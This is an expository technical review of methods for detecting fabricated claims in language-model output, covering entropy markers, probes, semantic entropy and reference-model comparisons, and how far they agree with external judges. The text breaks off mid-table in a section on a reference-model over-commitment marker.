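# Detecting hallucination from a model's internal signals, and how far those signals agree with external judges

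## What is being compared, and how agreement is measured

Large language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and some of what they write is false. This is commonly called hallucination, a term that covers many kinds of error, from a summary that departs from its source to a botched calculation. The kind at issue here is fabrication, meaning a specific claim that the model states as fact and that is false or has no support, such as an invented court case or a date that is off by a year.

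An external judge, or "verifier", looks up each claim and labels it as supported or unsupported. The judge may be a person, but more often it is another language model with a search engine or a set of reference answers. This work is slow. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single sentence can break into tens of claims that each take several searches. The alternative is a risk marker, a score computed from the generating model's own probabilities or activations without consulting outside evidence. It is meant to rise when fabrication is more likely.

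Researchers usually test a marker by comparing it with a judge's labels, and the agreement is often only moderate. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) instead used a marker to support the judge, a Claude model with web search. Chakrabarti cited the agreement between the marker and the judge's labels (an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) as a reason to rely on the labels without validating the judge again. Whether that level of agreement can justify trusting a judge or a marker depends first on what each of them computes.

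### One sentence, two outputs

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them got the title or the year right. Without the title, ChatGPT's answer amounts to "Adam Kalai completed a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002." The university is correct, but the year should be 2001, and nothing in the wording shows which claim is true.

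A marker works on the numbers behind the words. At every position the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and then picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these next-token probabilities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "PhD at" the model gives 0.96 to "Carnegie" and 0.04 to one other university. After "in" it gives 0.35 to 2002, 0.30 to 2001, 0.20 to 2003 and 0.15 to 2000. Entropy condenses each distribution into a single number that grows as the probability spreads out:

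H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is about 0.17 nats at the university and about 1.34 nats at the year. The marker outputs only these two numbers for this sentence. Here the higher one falls on the invented claim, as desired. If the model had given 2002 a probability of 0.96, the entropy would have been low even though the claim was still false, because entropy depends only on how the probability is spread, not on which year is right.

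Other markers are computed from hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each of the model's layers outputs for each token before the model computes probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a hidden state. The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1: p = σ(w·h + b). On the Kalai sentence, a working probe might output 0.1 at "Carnegie" and 0.8 at the year.

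For the same sentence, a judge instead labels the university "supported" and the year "unsupported", with no degrees in between. It bases each label on a search.

How much of a model a researcher can read depends on who runs it, and papers classify the levels of access differently. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of detectors, distinguishes black-box methods, which see only text, from grey-box methods, which also see probabilities, and white-box methods, which see hidden states or attention maps. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) count methods that use probabilities as white-box too. We use this wider sense here, so a white-box method is one that needs full next-token probabilities or something deeper. The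 practical barrier is much the same for methods that need probabilities and those that need hidden states, because many commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities, as Bouchard and Chauhan note.

### How a judge reaches a label

Chakrabarti's judge goes through each response in order. It extracts the atomic claims (statements too small to split further), marks the span of tokens that each claim occupies, runs web searches, and labels the claim based on the results. The comparison depends on these spans because a marker assigns numbers to token positions, the judge labels claims, and only the span connects the two. Obeso and colleagues reject older fact-checking pipelines because those pipelines rewrite the text as free-standing claims, which breaks the link to the original tokens. Their own judge, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, marks entities such as names, dates and citations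 directly in the text. They discard any span that they cannot confidently map back to the original tokens.

Two judges that search equally well can still produce different data if undecided claims are handled differently. Suppose neither judge can find the year Kalai finished the dissertation. Obeso and colleagues let their judge answer "Insufficient Information" and count such entities as hallucinated, so their dataset would label the year a hallucination. Chakrabarti drops claims on which the judge is undecided, so the year would not appear in that dataset. The evidence can also differ within one paper. For one of Chakrabarti's three benchmarks, the judge has no web search and compares each claim with a fixed set of ten web pages about the entity.

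"Unsupported" also differs from "false". *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes claims that a given body of evidence supports, contradicts or leaves undetermined. A two-way label has to put the undetermined claims in one of its two classes. Agnimo and colleagues note that in RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers written from supplied documents, a true statement counts as hallucinated if the documents do not contain it. A judge's label can therefore differ from the truth even when the judge applies the benchmark's definition correctly, and judges also make mistakes.

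### What "verifier-independent" can mean

Chakrabarti calls the marker in that paper a "verifier-independent white-box risk marker". "Verifier-independent" can mean at least three things, and some are stronger claims than others.

The weakest standard is that the marker can run without anyone consulting the judge. Nearly every marker meets it, because markers are meant to avoid the search. The probes of Obeso and colleagues meet it easily because they flag tokens as they appear, in the same forward pass that produces the text.

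Those same probes do not meet a stricter standard, that the marker be built without any judge labels. Obeso and colleagues trained them on about 25,000 samples, and Claude with web search labelled the long answers. A probe trained this way can learn the judge's habits along with whatever it learns about truth, so when researchers score it against new labels from the same judge, part of the agreement may simply be imitation. Other markers can depend on labels to a lesser extent. Belikova and Rykov point out that uncertainty scores usually need no training, but that calibrating a threshold for them takes labelled examples.

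On the strictest reading, an internal marker uses no model other than the one under test. Token entropy meets this condition, but semantic entropy does not, because it usually needs a second model to compare answers. It samples several answers to one prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy over the groups. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates. That makes three groups of one answer each, with an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Three matching dates would have given zero. Dates are trivial to group, but grouping sentences takes a second model. Bouchard and Chauhan use a version of DeBERTa, a smaller network that classifies whether one text entails or contradicts another, as does Chakrabarti.

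Semantic entropy requires even more outside processing when answers are long. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applied the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. Regenerating a sentence often changed its topic, for example from the person's family to their profession, so the entropy reflected uncertainty about what to mention next rather than about the facts. The adapted method splits each biography into claims (150 in total), reconstructs a question that each claim might answer, and measures entropy over new answers to those questions. At each step, something other than the generating model's own uncertainty can affect the score.

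Chakrabarti's marker also depends on an outside model. It compares the probabilities that the generating model and a stronger reference language model assign to the same text. If the generating model gives 2002 a probability of 0.35 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the gap in log-probability is ln 7, or about 1.95 nats. This calculation uses no judge labels, but the reference model had 14 billion parameters and the models under test had between 0.6 and 8 billion, so the marker can reflect facts that the smaller models never learned.

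| Marker | Judge needed when used? | Judge labels needed to build it? | Outside model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | No | No | No |
| Semantic entropy | No | No | Yes: an entailment model, and for long text a model that splits claims and writes questions |
| Probe trained on judge labels | No | Yes | Only the judge, during training |
| Label-free probe | No | No | Varies: none for a probe fitted to contrasting pairs of hidden states; an entailment model, during training, for a probe that predicts semantic entropy |
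| Reference-model comparison | No | No | Yes: a stronger language model, whenever the marker runs |

In what follows, a marker is "verifier-independent" if neither building it nor using it involves the judge's verdicts (the first two columns). Whether it depends on some other outside model is a separate question. A marker that is independent in all three respects can still make errors on the same claims as the judge.

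### AUROC and kappa on ten claims

The next example uses ten claims from a longer biography, each with an entropy score and a judge label. They include the year and the university from the Kalai sentence, and the numbers are again made up.

| Claim | Marker score | Judge label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the year) | 1.34 | unsupported |
| 2 | 1.10 | supported |
| 3 | 0.90 | unsupported |
| 4 | 0.70 | supported |
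| 5 | 0.60 | unsupported |
| 6 | 0.50 | supported |
| 7 | 0.40 | supported |
| 8 | 0.35 | unsupported |
| 9 | 0.30 | supported |
| 10 (the university) | 0.17 | supported |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unsupported item scores higher than a random supported one, with ties counting as half. Four unsupported and six supported claims make 24 pairs. The year scores higher than all six supported claims, claim 3 higher than five of them, claim 5 higher than four, and claim 8 higher than two. The unsupported claim therefore scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

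Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, so the marker's scores first need a cut-off. Flag everything above 0.55 and the marker flags claims 1 to 5. It then agrees with the judge on seven claims of the ten. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. The marker flags half the claims and the judge rejects 40% of them, so two unrelated labellers with those habits would agree on 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50%. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

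κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

If the cut-off is raised to 1.2, the marker flags only the year. Raw agreement is still seven out of ten, but chance agreement rises to 58%, because a labeller that passes almost everything will often match a judge that passes most things. Kappa therefore falls to 0.29. The AUROC stays the same because it summarises the whole ranking and doesn't use a cut-off.

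The two measures also treat the judge differently. Kappa is symmetrical, so swapping the marker and the judge gives the same value. AUROC treats the judge's labels as correct and scores the marker against them, so every judge error counts against the marker. Neither calculation uses the actual truth of the claims.

With so few items, one changed label can shift both numbers substantially. If the judge had found a page with the wrong year and labelled claim 1 as supported, the AUROC would have dropped from 0.71 to 0.52. If it had labelled claim 8 as supported instead, the AUROC would have risen to 0.86. Published results can have this problem too, because the precision of an AUROC is limited by the size of the smaller class. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four detectors on 200 trivia questions with each of two small models. The models answered so few questions correctly (6.0% and 2.5%)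 that the AUROCs rested on 12 correct answers for one model and five for the other. The 95% intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, and the top detector could not be distinguished from the runners-up for either model.

### What "moderate" means

An AUROC of 0.70 lies two fifths of the way from guessing to perfection, which gives little idea of what such a marker would be like to use. A simple model of the scores helps. Assume that the scores of sound claims follow a bell curve, and that the scores of fabrications follow a curve of the same width, shifted upward by d standard deviations. Then

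AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the formula from the means and variances of the two groups. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two random draws, and the difference between two independent draws varies √2 times as much as either one. A worked case in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* has a shift of 0.752 and an area of 0.702. For an AUROC of exactly 0.70 the shift is about 0.74 standard deviations, and the two curves share roughly 71% of their area.

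With the cut-off halfway between the two averages, the marker correctly flags Φ(d/2) of the fabrications, about 64%, and wrongly flags 1 − Φ(d/2) of the sound claims, about 36%. Kappa is then 0.29 if half of all claims are fabrications, but 0.21 if only 20% are, even though the marker and cut-off are the same. The table gives the same conversion for other values.

| AUROC | Separation (standard deviations) | Fabrications caught | Sound claims flagged | Kappa, 50% fabricated | Kappa, 20% fabricated |
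|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57% | 43% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 64% | 36% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 72% | 28% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 82% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The share of a marker's alarms that are false depends on the base rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are fabrications. A marker with an AUROC of 0.70 and a midpoint cut-off flags 129 of them, but it also flags 284 of the 800 sound claims, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. If 500 of the claims were fabrications, only 36% of the alarms would be false. AUROC is the same in both cases because it is calculated from pairs of one fabricated and one sound claim, regardless of how common each type is. A stricter cut-off improves agreement only slightly when 20% of claims are fabrications. The best achievable kappa is then about 0.24, and the marker catches only about 44% of the fabrications at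 that cut-off.

These conversions are only a rough guide, since real scores need not form bell curves of equal width. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured almost the same AUROC for token entropy (0.712) and semantic entropy (0.714). Under the bell-curve model, either marker, tuned to flag 10% of sound entities, would catch about 31% of the hallucinated ones. In practice, token entropy caught 30% and semantic entropy caught 39%. Anyone who can tolerate few false alarms would therefore prefer semantic entropy on this data, but the AUROCs don't show this advantage.

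### Tokens, claims and answers

AUROCs from different papers also can't be compared directly, because some papers score each token, some each claim or named entity, and some the whole answer. Changing the unit changes which items are compared, how many of them are bad, and often the rule for combining scores. Belikova and Rykov argue that a detection score describes a detector on a particular benchmark, not the detector alone.

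Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, scored the same biographies by claim and by sentence. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best AUROC was 0.80 by claim and 0.68 by sentence. The judge accepted 72% of claims but 46% of sentences, presumably because one wrong detail is enough for it to reject a sentence. The researchers also left out subjective claims but kept every sentence, so the two AUROCs are not a like-for-like comparison of detectors. Their methods compare repeated samples and need no access to internals, but the choice between claims and sentences also affects the scores of white-box markers.

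Scoring a whole answer requires a rule for merging many scores into one. The maximum works for checking whether an answer contains any fabrication, while the average is better for measuring how much of it is sound. *CORTEX* (2026), a detector for answers that draw on retrieved documents, gives an answer the highest score among its tokens. For confidence scores, the equivalent rule is to take the lowest. Bouchard and colleagues found that, compared with averaging, this cut the correlation with an answer's factuality by a mean of 0.10 to 0.17.

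The maximum token score has its own weakness, because long answers can look risky merely for being long. If each token of a sound answer has an independent 1% chance of a stray high score, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Agnimo and colleagues include token count among their baselines to check whether uncertainty scores add anything beyond length.

Scoring by token has the opposite problem. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) pools the tokens of many incorrect answers and computes one AUROC over the pool. Few of these tokens are hallucinated, so the paper treats the precision-recall curve as more informative, because it tracks the share of flagged tokens that are actually hallucinated. Pooling also gives long claims more weight than short ones. In addition, most tokens in a false claim are not wrong themselves. Obeso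 and colleagues observe that perhaps only the final "02" is wrong in "born in 2002", yet a label on the phrase covers every token. For evaluation, they therefore give each entity the highest score among its tokens.

AUROC can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed by claim or by token. Suppose every false claim spans five tokens, only one of which is wrong, and a marker is high on that token and equally low on all others. If each claim is scored by its highest token value, the AUROC is 1.00. If tokens are scored individually, one in five of the tokens in false claims ranks above every token in true claims and the other four tie with them, so the AUROC is 0.60. Chakrabarti reports a token-level AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, which could come from a weak marker or from a precise marker compared with a judge that marks wide spans.

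## The view that fabrication shows as weak commitment

A language model writes a date it has never learned as fluently as one it has. According to the oldest view of internal markers, the model gives nearly all the probability to one continuation when it has learned a fact, but spreads it over several when it has not. This spread is low commitment, and it can serve as a warning that the model may be fabricating.

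The strongest argument for this view comes from pretraining. At each position the model is penalised by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose nothing in the training data favours any one of four years. A model that gives each year 0.25 is penalised by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, whichever year comes next. A model that gives one year 0.97 and each of the others 0.01 is penalised by almost nothing a quarter of the time and by 4.61 nats otherwise, for an average of 3.46. Training therefore pushes the model to spread its probability wherever it has no basis for choosing. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that when training data supports a text well, the context leaves only a few plausible next tokens, and that entropy rises as the context constrains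 the next token less.

This argument covers only pretraining. Developers then train chatbots further on whole responses, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that this later stage made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable estimates of whether its answers were correct. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the warning remains in a finished chatbot.

### Entropy from a single pass

The simplest marker is length-normalised entropy, the average of the entropy at each token in the answer. Villani and colleagues tested it, along with many other methods, on ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with labels from a GPT-4.1-nano judge. The difference between faithful and hallucinated answers at a single token was small, with a median of 0.19 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55 under the bell-curve model from the previous section. Averaging over the answer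 separates them better, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.78 for Llama-3-8B, depending on the dataset, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

An average can hide one bad token among many good ones, so Villani and colleagues also built a score from the mean entropy h̄ and the highest entropy h_max in the answer:

score = √( F₀(h̄) · F₀(h_max) )

Here F₀(x) is the share of tokens with entropy at most x in a reference set, ideally one of faithful answers. The score did little better than the plain average, with 0.57 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B and 0.62 to 0.74 on GPT-4o-mini, even though the researchers built the reference set from the same answers they scored. They also proved that the chance of detection approaches 1 as answers get longer. But the proof assumes that hallucinated answers have higher entropy on average, which is the point in dispute, so it isn't evidence for the view.

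When the answer is only a name or a date, most of the choice happens at its first token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip any spaces, punctuation or "Answer:" label, take the 100 most probable tokens at the first position with real content, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if the 100 tokens share it equally. If someone asks for each fact in the Kalai sentence separately, the made-up numbers give entropies of 0.17 nats for the university and 1.34 for the year, which become confidences of 0.96 and 0.71.

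Gabriel and Wang tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. First-token confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.700 for asking the model how confident it was. First-token confidence did much better on PopQA (0.875), where the models answered only 24% of questions correctly, than on TriviaQA (0.764), where they answered 59% correctly. This difference fits the theory's prediction that entropy works best where models lack the facts, but the results of Villani and colleagues don't. For Llama-3-8B, they found that length-normalised entropy did worst on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, and best on arithmetic word problems.

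### Grouping answers by meaning

Token entropy has a well-known flaw, which is that it also rises when the model is choosing between two wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy, which researchers introduced in 2023 and developed further in 2024, removes this effect because it runs over groups of sampled answers instead of wordings. Two answers belong to the same group, or cluster, if each entails the other:

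SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the total probability of the sampled answers in cluster C, rescaled so that the cluster probabilities sum to 1. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each cluster.

Suppose ten answers about Kalai's university read "Carnegie Mellon" five times, "CMU" three times and "Carnegie Mellon University" twice, while ten answers about the year read 2002 four times, 2001 three times and 2003 three times. The two questions look about equally uncertain if each wording counts as a separate answer, with entropies of 1.03 nats for the university and 1.09 for the year. Grouping the answers by meaning reduces the university's entropy to zero, because all ten answers name the same place, but leaves the year's at 1.09.

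Semantic entropy is an improvement in principle, but recent comparisons show little practical gain over markers that need less computation. In the tests by Villani and colleagues, it scored from 0.53 to 0.77 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.53 to 0.65 on GPT-4o-mini, where it scored below length-normalised entropy on all eight datasets. The discrete version did somewhat better, scoring from 0.56 to 0.80 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.55 to 0.68 on GPT-4o-mini. On the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested, semantic entropy beat token entropy only at a low rate of false alarms.

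Gabriel and Wang compared their marker, first-token confidence, with a close relative of semantic entropy, the share of answers that fall in the same cluster as the model's main answer. This share had an average AUROC of 0.793, slightly below that of first-token confidence, and required generating ten extra answers per question and clustering the answers. First-token confidence was statistically clearly better in only three of the six pairings of model and dataset, so the two methods performed about equally well. Their scores correlated at 0.67 on average, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. Both seem to measure mostly the same thing, at least for short answers.

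Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoid repeated sampling in another way. Researchers compute semantic entropy by sampling answers to a set of training questions, then train a probe to predict it from a hidden state. The probe can use the hidden state at the last token before the answer, so it can give a warning before the model starts writing. Because training doesn't use true or false labels, a false answer that the model repeats in every sample becomes a low-entropy training example, and the probe learns to pass similar answers.

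More recent work on AI agents also supports the idea that hidden states can predict variation across repeated runs. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent several times on the same question and used hidden states from partway through to predict how much its behaviour would vary across complete runs. With three partial runs, the AUROC was 0.81. That figure seems to come from an easier version of the task, which leaves out the middle 60% of questions when ranked by variability.

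### When the right answer is among the candidates

The markers so far measure how widely the probability spreads. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, asked how much of it falls on the right answer. They examined the commitment step, the token position at which the model settles which answer it will give. When a prompt asks for a short answer, an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests) starts answering immediately, so the commitment step is the first token. There the researchers added up the probability of every token that could begin the correct answer:

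P_mass(t; c) = Σ P(v | question, text so far), summed over all tokens v in S_c

The set S_c contains the first tokens of all accepted names for the answer c, in several capitalisations. It usually has 12 to 20 members.

In their worked example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St". A further 0.011, presumably on rarer variants, brings the total for the correct answer to 0.501. The token "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, has 0.312. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the single most probable token, so the model outputs "Mos" even though the correct answer is more probable overall. Token entropy would be high here, but it would be just as high if the model were certain of the cathedral and undecided only about the spelling. Repeated sampling could both warn of an error and recover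 the correct answer. If answers that begin with "Saint", "St" or "C" go on to name the cathedral, about half the samples would be right, and they would form the largest cluster.

Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 questions each, from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained none of the accepted names. They called a hallucination a commitment failure if the correct answer had at least 0.2 of the probability at the commitment step. Between 16% and 47% of hallucinations were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size.

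| Model | Errors with at least 0.2 on the right answer | Errors that also begin with a wrong token | Average probability of that wrong token | AUROC of ordinary token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16% | 2.9% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 17% | 3.6% | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26% | 5.7% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 6.0% | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 | 0.71 |
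| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 7.6% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 8.8% | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures. Llama's errors fell from 2,559 at 1B to 1,659 at 70B, while its commitment failures rose from 401 to 780. The threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the share of errors that are commitment failures also rises from the smallest models to the largest at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The Qwen series is a less clean test of the effect of size because its largest model belongs to an older generation than the others.

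Yeom and colleagues claim in their subtitle that larger models misfire "despite knowing the answer", but the evidence for this is weaker than the headline figure suggests. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token fit the correct answer and the error came later. In one example, the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model replies "Adam Lambert". The probability on "Adam" counts towards the correct answer, even though the model may have been favouring "Adam Lambert" from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish these cases. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct, because matching against a list of names rejects a correct answer written in a form that isn't on the list.

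In the cleaner cases, the model's first token was already wrong even though the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. These cases make up 3% to 10% of all hallucinations. Even here the measure can overstate the model's knowledge, because "Saint" and "C" begin many names besides the cathedral's.

Split spellings, as in the Saint Basil's example, explain these cleaner cases mainly in small models and in base models (those without instruction tuning). In Qwen3.5 9B, a single spelling typically held about 98% of the correct answer's probability, and in the 72B model nearly all of it. The larger instruction-tuned models failed because they gave one wrong token a high probability, averaging 0.57 in the 72B model. In base models of every size, this average stayed near 0.30. Yeom and colleagues tried choosing the most probable group of spellings instead of the most probable token. This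 corrected 6% to 7% of the cleaner cases in the two largest base models, but only about 2% in their instruction-tuned versions.

This result partly supports the weak-commitment view. Many wrong answers come from a distribution divided among candidates that often include the right answer. But instruction tuning seems to make the winning token more probable even when it is wrong, which leaves less spread for a marker to detect.

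A deployed system can't use P_mass as a risk marker, because computing it requires the true answer. Its AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 on the instruction-tuned models therefore doesn't show how well a real detector could perform. Ordinary token probability doesn't require the true answer, and its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, with the two lowest values in the two largest models.

Longer answers raise a further problem, because the commitment step has to be located before a marker can be measured there. Yeom and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 9B for full sentences and aligned 500 responses at the point where the answer appeared. The most uncertain token was the commitment step in only 20% of responses and was within one position of it in 32%. Entropy at that step was higher on average for hallucinated answers, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The paper is inconsistent about the probability of the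 right answer in these hallucinated responses. The main text gives an average of 0.77 at the commitment step, but an appendix describes it as close to zero throughout, so the finding on short answers is safer to rely on.

### Commitment without correctness

The main objection to this view is that a model can settle firmly on a false answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues (2025) documented errors that models make with high certainty even though they demonstrably have the right knowledge, a pattern they call CHOKE ("certain hallucinations overriding known evidence"). If such errors are common, the argument from pretraining covers only part of the problem, because it explains why missing knowledge should produce spread but doesn't imply that every false answer comes from missing knowledge.

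*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures commitment and correctness separately in the same hidden states. Kumaran had Gemma 3 27B answer 2,000 factual questions with four options each. In a later prompt, the model was given its own answer and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran recorded the hidden state immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, and trained two probes on it. The probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.95, and the probe for correctness reached 0.64. Gemma 4 31B gave nearly the same figures, 0.94 and 0.66. In both models the two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions in the hidden state, so the model's commitment to an answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

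The gap between the probes is striking but partly expected, because the decision is the model's own next action, produced without random sampling, while correctness depends on the outside world. This study also uses "commitment" in a different sense, to mean the choice to show an answer. A model could make that choice while its probability was spread over several options.

Kumaran also tested a measure much closer to first-token confidence, the probability of the chosen option after a calibration step. In four models answering without written reasoning, its AUROC for correctness was between 0.62 and 0.80, and it beat the models' stated confidence in almost every comparison. It predicted abstention about as well as it predicted correctness, whereas stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer much better than whether the answer was right. These results partly support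 the weak-commitment view, because probabilities at the moment of choice carried information about whether the answer was right.

The support is weaker for models that reason at length before answering. In the two such models whose probabilities Kumaran could read, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.74. The preceding text has often determined a reasoning model's final answer, so the answer token can have a high probability even if the model was uncertain earlier. A marker for these models would have to detect uncertainty in the reasoning, and researchers have not agreed on how to do that.

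A model working as an agent has more steps at which it can settle on something wrong. An agent that misinterprets a question may search for documents that fit its interpretation, which makes its later steps look consistent. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. At each step they compared the hidden states of the different runs, and took similarity as a sign that the agent had settled. When the states were more similar at the fourth step, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs, with a correlation of −0.35.

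Similarity did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly, and 0.932 on the 21 where it usually gave the same wrong answer. The difference was not statistically significant, and similarity would need to be higher for correct answers to help detect errors. Probes trained to tell correct runs from incorrect ones did no better than chance, though the test was hard because the agent got most questions right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten.

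Similar hidden states also don't prove that the agent was committed, because runs that retrieve the same documents will have similar hidden states anyway. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did (a correlation of −0.63), and after the researchers controlled for that overlap, the hidden states added no measurable predictive power. The association between hidden-state similarity and stable behaviour also disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

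In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta told the agent partway through to commit to one strategy. Its behaviour became 28% less variable than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve. They conclude that such a signal can help decide which questions need more runs or a human reviewer, but that a separate check is needed to tell whether the answer is correct. Despite the paper's title, the experiments can't show that any commitment was premature, because Mehta and Datta never observed an agent rejecting evidence that would have corrected it.

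### What the markers were meant to catch

Defenders of these markers reply that they were never meant to catch confident errors. Semantic entropy targets confabulations, which are false answers that are arbitrary and so change from one sample to the next. The 2024 paper treats consistent errors as a separate problem. Gabriel and Wang write that first-token confidence "is not expected to reliably identify high-confidence falsehoods". Villani and colleagues accept that no test on entropies can work if hallucinated and faithful answers have the same entropies, as might happen if the training data was wrong.

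This is a fair defence of the methods, and it changes how their scores should be read. Benchmarks usually put confabulations and confident errors under one label. Since AUROC averages over the false claims, the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds:

AUROC = (1 − s) · A_confabulated + s · A_confident

where s is the share of false claims that are confident errors. Suppose a marker scores 0.90 on confabulations and 0.50, no better than guessing, on confident errors. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall AUROC is 0.70. If confident errors look even more certain than typical true claims, so that the marker scores 0.30 on them, a third of the errors being confident is enough to give the same 0.70. A moderate AUROC can therefore come from a marker that works well on one kind of fabrication and fails on the other.

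The reply would be stronger if researchers could identify confabulations without using spread. If an error counts as a confabulation only because the samples disagree, semantic entropy detects confabulations by definition. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, tried to sort errors by their cause instead. Some prompts contained invented technical terms, to force a gap in knowledge, and others contained ambiguous words, to lead the model towards the wrong meaning. Korun measured how closely the hidden states matched one of 40 clusters from ordinary text. The match was closest for the ambiguous prompts and loosest for the invented terms, as the defenders would predict. But the model was GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, and the difference was statistically significant in only 8 of 20 repetitions after correction for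 multiple tests.

Even if the distinction holds, a user can't apply it to a single answer. High entropy is a reason to check the answer, but low entropy can occur with either a learned fact or an error to which the model assigns high probability. Such confident errors may also make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger. In the cleaner cases that Yeom and colleagues isolated, the average probability of the wrong token rose from about 0.3 in the smallest instruction-tuned models to about 0.5 or more in the largest.

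## The view that the danger lies in over-commitment the model cannot detect

Markers based on the spread of a model's probabilities miss errors to which the model gives high probability. Chakrabarti argues that no marker built only from the model's own probabilities can fix this, and therefore adds a stronger reference model. The generating model is over-committed where it gives its chosen token more probability than the reference model does, and its entropy there may still be low. Chakrabarti also argues that this hidden disagreement persists after a fabrication, makes the next one more likely, and accounts for a growing share of the error as models get larger.

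### The gap between two models

At a given position, let p_M(x) be the probability that the generating model assigns to token x, and p_O(x) the probability that the reference model (the "oracle" in the paper) assigns to it. The gap is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

A positive gap means that the generating model gives the token more probability. To summarise a position, Chakrabarti averages over all candidate tokens, weighting each by p_M. The average gap is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only if the two are identical. For any quantity, the mean of the square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

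E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the first term squared bias and the second "decoding risk". Here is a made-up position with three candidate tokens:

| Token | p_M | p_O | δ | p_M × δ | p_M × δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.219 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.92 | −0.18 | 0.168 |
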